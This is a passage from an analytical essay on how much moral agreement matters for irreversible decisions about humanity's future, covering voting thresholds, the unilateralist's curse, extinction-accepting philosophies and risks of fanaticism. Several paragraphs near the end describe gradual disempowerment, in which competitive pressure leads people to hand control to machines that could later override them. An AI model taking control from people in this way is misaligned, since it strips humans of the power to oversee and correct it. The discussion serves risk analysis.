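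Procedures take time to set up, so a society that wants to use one in an emergency would have to agree on it beforehand. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Forethought warns that even a few minimal moral rules for the whole world could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

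### Reflecting faster with AI

If people with AI advisers could achieve in three years what would otherwise take a thousand, they could finish MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection in 30 years. Gloor mentions a related approach, in which an AI acts on a simulation of what its human overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time.

Speed in other fields may not carry over to ethics. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, where the criteria for success are relatively clear, and moral questions are rarely like that. Some of the evidence also takes time to collect. People can't learn what it is like to grow up in a new kind of society until children have grown up in it, and four such experiments in a row would take about a century.

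The computer engineer Wei Dai fears that ideological upheaval could derail a long reflection. AI systems could produce persuasive arguments faster than people could examine them, and might corrupt people's values by accident or because someone asked them to. For example, a new moral movement might win over half the world in a year, and its members might then alter their own minds so that they could never leave it. Dai wants AI designers to treat this risk as their own responsibility, and to remember that the users of a safe AI can themselves be unsafe.

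Upheaval would do less lasting damage if people could still change their minds afterwards. A ban on irreversible changes to one's own values would help. Some communities could also reflect without AI advisers, so that others could compare those communities' conclusions with their own and look for signs of manipulation. Those communities would need far longer than thirty years, and the rest of the world would have to be willing to wait.

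## Why a large majority differs from near-unanimity

Some people would probably still disagree even after a very long wait. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and 90% of them agree on what to do with the galaxies. That leaves 800 million dissenters. If 99% agree, there are 80 million, and if 99.9999% agree, there are 8,000. The importance of the last few per cent of agreement depends on whether the dissenters have only votes, or also property, or the means to do something that nobody else can stop.

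### Votes

Under majority rule, a proposal passes whether 800 million people oppose it or 8,000 do. Wider agreement may make the decision easier to enforce, but it doesn't change the decision. Under a unanimity rule, a single dissenter can block a proposal, so it fails with 99.9999% support just as it does with 90%. Under any rule in between, extra support changes the outcome only if it takes a proposal past the threshold. A 95% rule, for example, would reject a plan with 90% support and pass one with 99%.

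A classic method for choosing the threshold comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up. As the rule requires more people to agree, the harm this person expects from being outvoted falls, reaching zero under unanimity. But the effort of reaching a decision climbs steeply near unanimity. A group that needs 60% support can replace a member who asks too much, whereas if it needs everyone, each member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the effort.

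The figures in the table are invented. In this example, being outvoted on the irreversible decision does 20 times as much harm as being outvoted on the ordinary one, while reaching agreement takes the same effort for both.

| Share that must agree | Reaching agreement | Being outvoted (ordinary) | Total (ordinary) | Being outvoted (irreversible) | Total (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5 | 20 | 25 | 400 | 405 |
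| 67% | 8 | 10 | 18 | 200 | 208 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 33 | 60 | 90 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.3 | 100.3 | 6 | 106 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, the best rule rises from 67% for the ordinary decision to 90% for the irreversible one. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to want something close to unanimity when a decision could do them severe damage. Their example is towns that require nearly all neighbouring owners to agree before somebody can change the permitted use of a plot of land.

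Buchanan and Tullock's argument fits irreversible decisions imperfectly. They imagine a person who expects to win some votes and lose others, but people voting on what happens to the galaxies may already know which side they are on, and the losers will get no second vote. They accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into lasting blocs, one of which is already dominant. A unanimity rule also favours whatever happens if no proposal passes, so one person could block space settlement if settling required everyone's consent, or keep it legal if banning it did.

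Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, weigh similar dangers, which they call "oppression" and "blocking". Under the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, any amendment needed every state's consent, and between 1781 and 1783 single states vetoed several proposals to let Congress raise taxes. In Dixon and Holden's model, the best threshold rises with the stakes, reaching unanimity if the worst outcomes are bad enough. It falls as the number of voters grows, because each voter becomes less likely to end up in an oppressed minority and more likely to see a few others block a useful change. They calculate that if the thresholds for amending the US Constitution were right in 1789, the House of Representatives should now need only 53% instead of two thirds.

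In the model, the extremely high stakes of a vote on what to do with the galaxies favor a high threshold, while the presence of 8 billion voters favors a low one. But the effect of numbers depends on voters forming their preferences independently. If whole religions or nations vote together, 8 billion people may behave more like a few dozen voters, which strengthens the case for a high threshold.

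High thresholds also change who has influence. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) studies a committee that keeps voting until one option has enough support, when delay is bad for its members. If the committee needs more than a simple majority, control of the outcome shifts from the voter in the middle to more extreme voters. Under a 99% rule, a plan for the galaxies would need support from some of the most reluctant people on Earth.

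However, a separate argument supports a high threshold when people are still learning. Messner and Polborn (2008), in *The option to wait in collective decisions*, modelled voters who can carry out an irreversible project now or wait until they know more about what they want. According to the later version, *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (2012), the best rule requires more than a simple majority. Such a rule can also lead voters to approve a project earlier than they would under majority rule. One plausible reason is that supporters who expect a minority to block the project later have less to gain by waiting.

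### Votes that go round in circles

Voting can also fail to settle anything. Suppose three equal groups must choose between settling all the galaxies, half of them or none.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | Half | None |
| B | Half | None | All |
| C | None | All | Half |

Two thirds of people prefer all to half, two thirds prefer half to none, and two thirds prefer none to all. Whichever plan wins, a large majority would vote to replace it. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve this by itself, because with 100 plans and 100 groups arranged in the same way, every plan would lose to some other plan by 99% to 1%.

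Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity, but they show that a 64% rule prevents them if people's attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, each person must have a favourite plan and prefer plans closer to it, and people's favourites must form a single cluster that thins out towards the edges. Against any rival plan, at least 1/*e* of voters, or about 37%, will then prefer the average of everyone's favourites. The rival can therefore win at most about 63%, just short of the threshold.

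Under simple majority rule, the middle voter's favourite plan beats every other plan if the plans differ in only one way, such as the number of galaxies to settle. Caplin and Nalebuff (1990) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that this fails when plans differ in more than one way. Real plans would, since people would also disagree about which minds to create and who should govern them. The paper shows that the 64% rule works in such cases under weaker conditions than Caplin and Nalebuff first assumed.

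Those conditions could still fail for the decisions that matter most. If half of humanity wanted to fill the galaxies with blissful minds and the other half wanted to leave them empty, people's preferred outcomes would form two clusters instead of one. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a stable result, and a plan that passed with 64% support would permanently overrule 2.9 billion people.

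### Property

If people divide the galaxies instead of voting on a single plan, dissenters control whatever they own. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach and everyone gets an equal share. The dissenters would own 100 million if 90% of people agreed, 10 million if 99% did, and 1,000 if 99.9999% did. For someone in the majority with a linear view, raising agreement from 90% to 99% puts another 9% of the galaxies to good use, and further agreement adds at most 1%. Trade could leave both sides better off than these shares suggest. But if the majority thought the dissenters' plans were terrible rather than just worthless, even 1% of the galaxies could matter a great deal.

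A group's share of the population can be very different from its share of power. Suppose the richest 1% own 40% of everything and are the only dissenters. Then 99% of people agree, but the dissenters control 400 million galaxies. If the dissenters are instead the poorest 10%, who own 0.1% of everything, they control only a million. A survey that counted everyone equally would show more agreement in the first case, although the dissenters there control 400 times as much. This is why Forethought asks about agreement among people with power.

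Small shares can also grow. If the dissenters start with 1% of all resources and their holdings grow 3% a year while everyone else's grow 2%, they will own half of everything after about 470 years. If they start with one millionth, this takes about 1,400 years. Near-unanimity would therefore delay this by less than a thousand years, a small part of MacAskill's long reflection. An agreement that fixed each group's claims at the start would prevent this if people could enforce it.

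### Acts that nobody can stop

Some technologies might let one person or a small group do something irreversible whatever everyone else wants, such as releasing an engineered virus. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The table applies this formula to the three groups of dissenters.

| Chance that each dissenter acts | 800 million dissenters | 80 million dissenters | 8,000 dissenters |
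|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Near-certain | Near-certain | 0.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 55% | 7.7% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |

In the top row, increasing agreement from 90% to 99% barely reduces the risk of disaster, because 80 million dissenters would still be expected to produce about 80 such acts. Increasing it from 99% to 99.9999% reduces the risk from near certainty to less than 1%. Almost all the benefit therefore comes after 99%, whereas with property most of it came before.

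If every generation had 8,000 dissenters and the same 0.8% chance of an act, the chance of at least one act over the 500 generations of a 10,000-year reflection would be about 98%.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than 8,000 people today. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen.

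These people are not the same as moral dissenters. Someone who wants revenge on the world may answer a survey about values like everyone else, and a person may be entirely peaceful but prefer to leave the galaxies empty. More moral agreement would therefore reduce the danger only if it also made people less willing to cause destruction.

Members of the residual are dangerous only if they also have the means to act. Bostrom compares imaginary weapons that would each take a team of five moderately skilled people a year to make. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without far stronger policing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

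The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation affects which levels of agreement matter. With a disease, one attacker might be enough. If anyone could easily make a bomb that destroys a city, it might take several hundred. If one in a million dissenters attacked, 800 million dissenters would produce about 800 attackers and 80 million about 80, so in the bomb case the difference between 90% and 99% agreement could be decisive.

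Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving it prevents a disaster only if the number of attackers needed to cause one lies between the residual's new size and its old one. Nobody knows that number to within a factor of a thousand. If it could lie anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance that it lies between the two sizes is about 7.5%.

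Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could protect against the full range of such weapons. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he regards as serious and already well known. One is that a government with this much power could make its own values permanent. He also suggests narrower measures, such as screening laboratory staff and letting only a few closely watched companies make DNA to order.

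Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Sceptics can also question each part of the calculation. If one dissenter in a million intends to attack, one in 1,000 of those has the skill and one in 10 of those avoids capture, *q* falls to one in 10 billion. The chance that any of 80 million dissenters succeeds is then about 0.8% instead of nearly 100%. But a technology that made the attack much easier could quickly raise that chance again.

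The formula also assumes that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's, which may be wrong because everyone faces the same technical obstacles. Suppose there is a 99% chance that amateurs cannot make the weapon at all, and a 1% chance that it is so easy that one dissenter in 10,000 would use it. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one dissenter succeeds is now only 1% with 80 million dissenters and about 0.55% with 8,000. When most of the uncertainty is about the technology, near-unanimity adds much less protection than the simple formula implies.

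### Mistakes by people who mean well

Full agreement about values would not remove the danger of unilateral action, because people who want the same things can still misjudge the facts. Suppose 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Doing so would be harmful, and each country has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it would be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. (The match with Caplin and Nalebuff's threshold is a coincidence.)

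In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The average judgement of a group may be accurate, but the most optimistic judgement determines whether anyone acts, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction and pays too much. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody has been able to eradicate them.

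Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone share their evidence first, although this is risky if the evidence is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a virus. Each person can also allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking, before acting, what the action would probably be worth given that everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, where four people could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the error in such estimates.

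The 20 countries could instead make a single decision as a group. If one country, picked at random, decides for all of them, the chance of a mistake falls from 64% to 5%. If they take a majority vote, at least 11 must be wrong, which has a chance of about one in 2 billion. This improvement depends on the countries' errors being independent. If all 20 rely on the same faulty climate model, most of them may make the same mistake and vote for it.

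It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a vote among those able to act, but this could exclude millions of people whom the action would affect. It could also exclude countries that thought the technology too dangerous to develop, leaving mostly voters who already favored it. A temporary halt can give people time to settle this. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to the agreement until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines.

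Rules that restrain unilateral action can cause the opposite error, which is blocking something good. If any of 20 countries can veto a good proposal, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 64%. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect a mistake about what would be best for everyone. Requiring unanimity therefore protects people against harmful proposals, but it also makes good ones much easier to block.

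Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice, since many people who brought progress defied nearly everyone around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, cites Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress of every kind. A commenter replies that in some such cases the opponents were not aiming at the common good, so the model does not apply. Another commenter suggests thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally. This would preserve the disagreement Mill valued while restraining irreversible acts.

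Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already control much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has fewer safeguards. The same is often true of irreversible decisions, because a later check is useless if nobody can undo the harm it finds.

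### Matching decisions to the kind of power involved

A vote settles a question only if the losing side cannot go ahead anyway. A world constitution could meet this condition once a world government controlled the main armed forces. Laws about digital minds might be enforceable as long as creating one required a large data centre, but they would be much harder to enforce if anyone could run one at home. Engineers could measure how much computing power such minds need, and inspectors could test whether they would find hidden ones.

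If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, claims on space are mostly a question of property. But a spacecraft that could copy itself might let a small group spread across a galaxy from a single launch. People could judge whether this is possible from the cost of the smallest such spacecraft and from whether later ones could overtake or stop it.

For engineered viruses, the main question is how many people could make one without anybody stopping them. Governments could ask people with ordinary training to attempt harmless versions of the necessary steps, and could send suppliers test orders to see whether they notice anything suspicious. The absence of a past disaster is much weaker evidence than these tests would provide. Even if the danger stayed constant, ruling out a yearly risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster.

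Advanced AI is closer to the example of the 20 countries while only a few companies and governments can build it. If one of them misjudges the danger, agreement among almost everyone else may not help. Agreement among these few developers might be enough to prevent a mistake, even if the public remained divided. We could estimate how long this will remain true from the number of developers, the cost of training a dangerous system and the time rivals need to catch up. If costs fall until millions of people can build such systems, agreement among 20 developers will no longer be enough, so any rules that depend on it have to be in place before then.

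## How minority views could raise or lower the risk of extinction

Rules for AI developers can protect people from a developer who misjudges a danger, but they offer less protection from someone who understands the danger and doesn't think human extinction would be a loss. A few people hold that view, for several very different reasons.

### Views on which extinction would be acceptable

In its simplest form, negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering matters morally, so no inhabited world could be better than an empty one. People who hold this view usually start from the worst-off and think that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for the torture of a child. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further and denies that happiness has any positive value. Knutsson (2017) writes that even after major accomplishments, his main feeling has been relief. If happiness is only the absence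 of trouble, an empty world is no worse for lacking happy inhabitants.

Antinatalists think that bringing people into existence is wrong, or at least harms them. David Benatar, their best-known philosopher, argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that avoiding pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence, whereas missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. A person who is never born therefore avoids much pain and loses nothing. Benatar concludes that it would be better if humanity died out, and sooner rather than later.

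Some environmentalists reach the same conclusion for the sake of other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Les Knight founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover. Most deep ecologists want a much smaller human population but don't want humans to go extinct.

Successionists would accept the end of humanity if better minds took over. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot" and thinks humans should step aside for beings with far better lives. Successionists and negative utilitarians could both accept human extinction but disagree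 bitterly about what should come next, because a vast population of robots might experience a great deal of suffering.

Some public figures are harder to classify. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with machines. Altman favoured merging, and wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI did not want to build "entities to replace" people. People could disagree forever about whether a merged being would still be human.

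### Accepting an end and causing one

Knutsson (2022) defends the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence, but separates it from longing for extinction or being glad about it. Similarly, a woman may think it would be less bad for her terminally ill father to die tonight than to suffer for another month, without wanting him dead or having a right to kill him. Benatar distinguishes dying out from being killed. People who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, so killing them would harm them even if their birth was a misfortune.

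Peaceful extinction through childlessness would require near-unanimity. Suppose that 99% of people have one child per couple, the other 1% have three, and all children follow their parents' example. The majority halves in each generation while the minority grows by half. After five generations the minority is larger, and from then on the world's population rises. Antinatalists who rely on persuasion therefore pose little danger to the species. But even a tiny group could be dangerous if it used force, because it would not need anyone else's consent.

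In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it terrorism. He had promoted "pro-mortalism", the view that it is better to die sooner, and had complained that nobody consents to being born. The attack did not threaten humanity's survival, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such beliefs lead to violence. But it shows that someone can go from believing that birth is a harm to attacking strangers, although Benatar's argument does not support that step.

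People with these views will probably exert most of their influence in lawful, undramatic ways. Knutsson thinks governments should spend less on settling space and deflecting asteroids, and more on preventing current extreme violence. He adds that someone less worried about extinction might be more willing to help an invaded country despite the risk of a wider war. Such priorities could slightly raise the risk of extinction, but so could those of voters who have never thought about extinction and would rather fund hospitals than telescopes.

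### What surveys show

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. About 78% said it would. The other 40 people chose "not bad", which could mean that they were indifferent or that they would welcome extinction, so they may not all be supporters. On average, respondents felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

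Fewer people think extinction is uniquely bad. Using a thought experiment of Parfit's, the researchers asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all the harm to people alive today comes with the first 80%, but only the last step, from 80% to everyone, prevents future generations from existing. The table shows the share who thought the last step made the bigger difference, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

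| Group | No prompt | Reminded of the long-term future | Told the future would be wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People whose top cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | 95% |

The people who worry most about extinction are therefore a moral minority too. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might lead others to agree with them, since people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the biggest shift came from telling people that the future would be wonderful, which is one of the points in dispute. In the first study, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51.

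Later work found similar priorities in the United States and China. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people, who thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people said the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Arguments did little to change how important they thought prevention was.

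People who expect or welcome the end of the world don't necessarily want humanity to go extinct, so surveys about it are easy to misread. Nearly a third of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 9% of 1,101 Americans said that thinking about the end of the world made them feel more excited than scared. Many of that 9% were presumably thinking of the Book of Revelation, and Christians who look forward to the Second Coming expect the faithful to live forever.

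These results don't show how many people would welcome extinction, let alone help to cause it. If one person in 1,000 would welcome it, a sample of 183 would have an 83% chance of including none of them. Larger samples have a different problem, because some people tick boxes carelessly or for fun. In the same YouGov survey, 2% of respondents chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

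### The world-destruction argument

Critics of negative utilitarianism argue that it would oblige anyone who could kill everyone to do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against a view of his own. R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958, imagining a ruler who could end the human race instantly and painlessly. Smart argued that negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to do it, which most people find monstrous. Ord raised the same objection in 2013.

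Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional, has a similar problem because it would require someone to kill everybody if happier beings would take their place. In the hypothetical example below, the killing is painless.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Traditional utilitarian total | Negative utilitarian total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity lives on | 100 | 10 | 90 | −10 |
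| Someone kills everyone and creates replacements | 300 | 50 | 250 | −50 |
| Someone kills everyone and creates nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The traditional utilitarian should choose the second outcome and the negative utilitarian the third. Both theories recommend killing everyone alive. If the choice were between the first two outcomes, only the negative utilitarian would spare humanity.

Knutsson thinks the traditional theory's implication is the worse of the two, because killing to prevent harm is often easier to justify than killing to create happiness. For example, vets put down injured animals, and police officers shoot people who are about to murder someone. These comparisons don't seem to help much, because the animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is a threat, while most of the people Smart's ruler would kill want to live and threaten nobody.

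The parallel still shows that a traditional utilitarian needs some other reason to reject the negative theory, but it doesn't show that either theory is acceptable. Anyone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject both verdicts and still give priority to relieving suffering among permissible actions. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to revise negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires ending all sentient life, by basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

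Another reply is that killing everyone would be a poor way to reduce suffering in practice. Wild animals would go on suffering with no humans left to help them, and an attempt could fail and leave the survivors in misery. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides and does not claim to settle the matter. Many critics will still think this reply misses the point, because it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on a prediction about the consequences.

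The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that apply only to the negative version. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that the traditional theory faces matching counterexamples, and worse ones. The same group's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist describing themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Knutsson also lists both among those who have endorsed the world-destruction argument, so people drawn to such a view can evidently still take the objection seriously.

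Moral uncertainty gives a negative utilitarian a reason for restraint. Suppose someone is 90% sure of negative utilitarianism and gives 10% credence to a view on which killing everyone would be 20 times as bad as negative utilitarianism says it would be good. The expected value of killing everyone is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so they should refuse. But nobody knows how to compare value across the two views. A person who expected astronomical suffering might replace the 1 with 1,000, which would make the expected value positive.

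Cooperation is a more dependable reason because it doesn't need that comparison. People who want to protect farm animals or digital minds need allies among the majority, and they would have none if people suspected their movement of wanting to kill everyone. Knutsson accepts that utilitarians of both kinds have strong practical reasons to compromise. Reciprocity is another reason, since negative utilitarians who felt entitled to impose their view on everyone by force would have little ground to object if successionists did the same and filled the galaxy with robots that might suffer.

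### Minorities as a brake on gambles

A minority can also make extinction less likely by refusing risks that a confident majority would take. For example, a technology might have a 90% chance of making the future ten times as valuable and a 10% chance of killing everyone. People with a linear view would accept this gamble because they value it at 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for leaving things alone. People with a satiable view might think success would make the future only a tenth better. They would refuse because they value the gamble at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

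If the majority accepted five such gambles in a row, humanity would have a 59% chance of surviving them all. If the minority could insist on waiting until each risk had fallen to 1%, the chance would be 95%. The majority would also gain if they lost little by waiting, since each gamble would be worth 9.9 to them instead of 9. But the minority's power to delay could do harm if they used it against something that protects people, such as a vaccine, or if the delay let a more reckless rival go first.

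Minorities also draw attention to dangers that most people ignore. In the 1980s and 1990s a small number of astronomers argued for a systematic search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it has since passed that target. The search was cheap, and people would have had no other way of learning that the danger was small, though Knutsson would say that some of the money might have relieved more suffering elsewhere. Arguments had little effect on the respondents in the American and Chinese studies, so a few persistent specialists may achieve more than a campaign to change everyone's priorities.

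### How a confident majority could end humanity

Suppose that 99% of people decide to copy their minds into computers and give up their bodies. After studying the question for a century, they are 95% sure that the copies will be conscious. If they are wrong, the copies will talk, trade and write poetry without experiencing any of it, and humanity will have avoided extinction only because the other 1% refused.

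Wider agreement would not make this mistake less likely. Even if eight billion people rely on the same theory of consciousness, the chance that it is false is still 5%. Dissenters protect humanity by living differently, even if their arguments are no better than the majority's, as long as the majority leaves them enough land and resources to do so.

A majority could also give way to machines without deciding to, as competition pushes firms to hand over one task after another. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes this pressure. The author says the most common vision of the institutional future he meets is an unspoken expectation that human primacy will end in some such way, and he does not consider it a positive one. Researchers call a similar process gradual disempowerment. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may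 be the hardest* illustrates it with a hammer factory that replaces first its line workers and then its managers.

People could lose control to machines without dying out, and they might live very comfortably if the machines cared about them. But they would have no way to make sure this continued. If the machines later needed farmland for something else, people with no economic or political power could do little to stop them. A firm that refused on its own to hand control to machines would lose business, so a minority worried about this outcome would have to win laws that bind everyone.

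Industry leaders say they don't want such a handover. When reports in November 2026 suggested that some people at Anthropic favoured handing decisions to AI, Amodei replied that turning governance over to it was "a bad idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. That dispute was about who should govern, not about extinction. Such public statements also do little to change the competitive pressure that *The Silent Consensus* describes.

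Open support for replacing humanity would split the people who want to prevent existential catastrophe. Those who care about humanity's potential because of what minds can experience and achieve might say that worthy successors had fulfilled it, while those who love human beings in particular would say that everything had been lost. Like the hedonists and preference theorists, the two groups could work together until replacement became possible.

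### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

Even people who would never harm anyone disagree about whether reducing the risk of extinction does good on average, across the futures that might follow. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that it does. Future people will probably shape the world to suit themselves and, to some extent, others, which should make it better than an empty one. If humans disappeared, whoever settled space instead might care less about suffering. Much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which might leave a damaged civilisation with crueller values.

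Sceptics answer that people have often shaped the world to suit themselves in ways that did terrible harm to others. Knutsson cites two specialists who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7. They disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8. The second specialist rated fish −7. These ratings are judgement calls, but chickens and fish greatly outnumber people. If the future resembled the present on a larger scale, even a traditional utilitarian might conclude that its total value was negative.

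Much depends on the weight a person gives to suffering. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of containing 100 units of happiness and a 40% chance of containing 30 units of suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 |
| 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 |

MacAskill's weights range from 4 to 10. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a confident answer in either direction seems premature. The option-value argument helps only if careful people end up in charge.

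The two sides can agree on much without resolving this disagreement. Nuclear war would cause enormous suffering and probably leave survivors, so both want to prevent it. Both have reason to keep advanced AI under control, since a system that killed everyone might then create vast numbers of suffering minds. Both can also support slower decisions about settling space, as long as the Earth is reasonably safe in the meantime.

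People who put preventing extinction first and people with suffering-focused views disagree about measures whose main effect is to keep the species going, such as sealed refuges for a few thousand survivors or early colonies on other planets. The first group sees these measures as a low-cost precaution, while the second thinks they may increase the risk of large-scale suffering, especially the colonies, which could begin an expansion that nobody is able to stop. The second group might still accept refuges on Earth if the first agreed to wait before launching anything into space and helped pay for laws against cruelty to any beings the survivors might create.

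## How minority views could raise or lower the risk of large-scale suffering

Laws against cruelty would matter even if humanity were in no danger of dying out. Some people might want their enemies to suffer. Others might threaten to cause suffering because they know somebody will pay to prevent it. Many might cause suffering without caring either way, as most buyers of cheap chicken do now.

### People who want others to suffer

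Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, describe three marks of a fanatic: complete certainty about facts and morals, a belief that humanity is divided into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. The most dangerous people have all three. A Nazi who was only 80% sure of his racial theories might still change his mind, and someone who hates a group but rejects violence will do that group less harm. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

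Most people believe to some extent that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering helps nobody. They usually apply this only to a few serious offenders and don't want endless punishment. Fanatics may drop both limits, counting everyone who disagrees with them as evil and thinking no punishment too severe. With advanced AI, they might be able to punish huge numbers of people, or digital copies of people, endlessly and with little effort.

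Althaus and colleagues count 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, and they think fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in China and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. They also estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people alive today are fanatics. That estimate is very rough, because it comes mostly from old surveys about support for violence and depends on how strictly one defines a fanatic.

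A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that unequal power is the real cause of atrocities. The Mongols and the European colonisers killed enormous numbers of people because their victims could not resist, and the Mongols tolerated other religions. The commenter says that abolishing fanaticism might prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The study also starts in 1800, so it leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic slave trade.

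The authors reply that conquerors who only want land or wealth have no reason to torture anyone forever and are open to bargains. This is a good reply about the worst outcomes, but it doesn't address the critic's other point, that a powerful ruler's values may change. People who could resist a ruler would have some protection whether the ruler was a fanatic, a conqueror or a kind person who later became cruel.

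### A survey about creating hell

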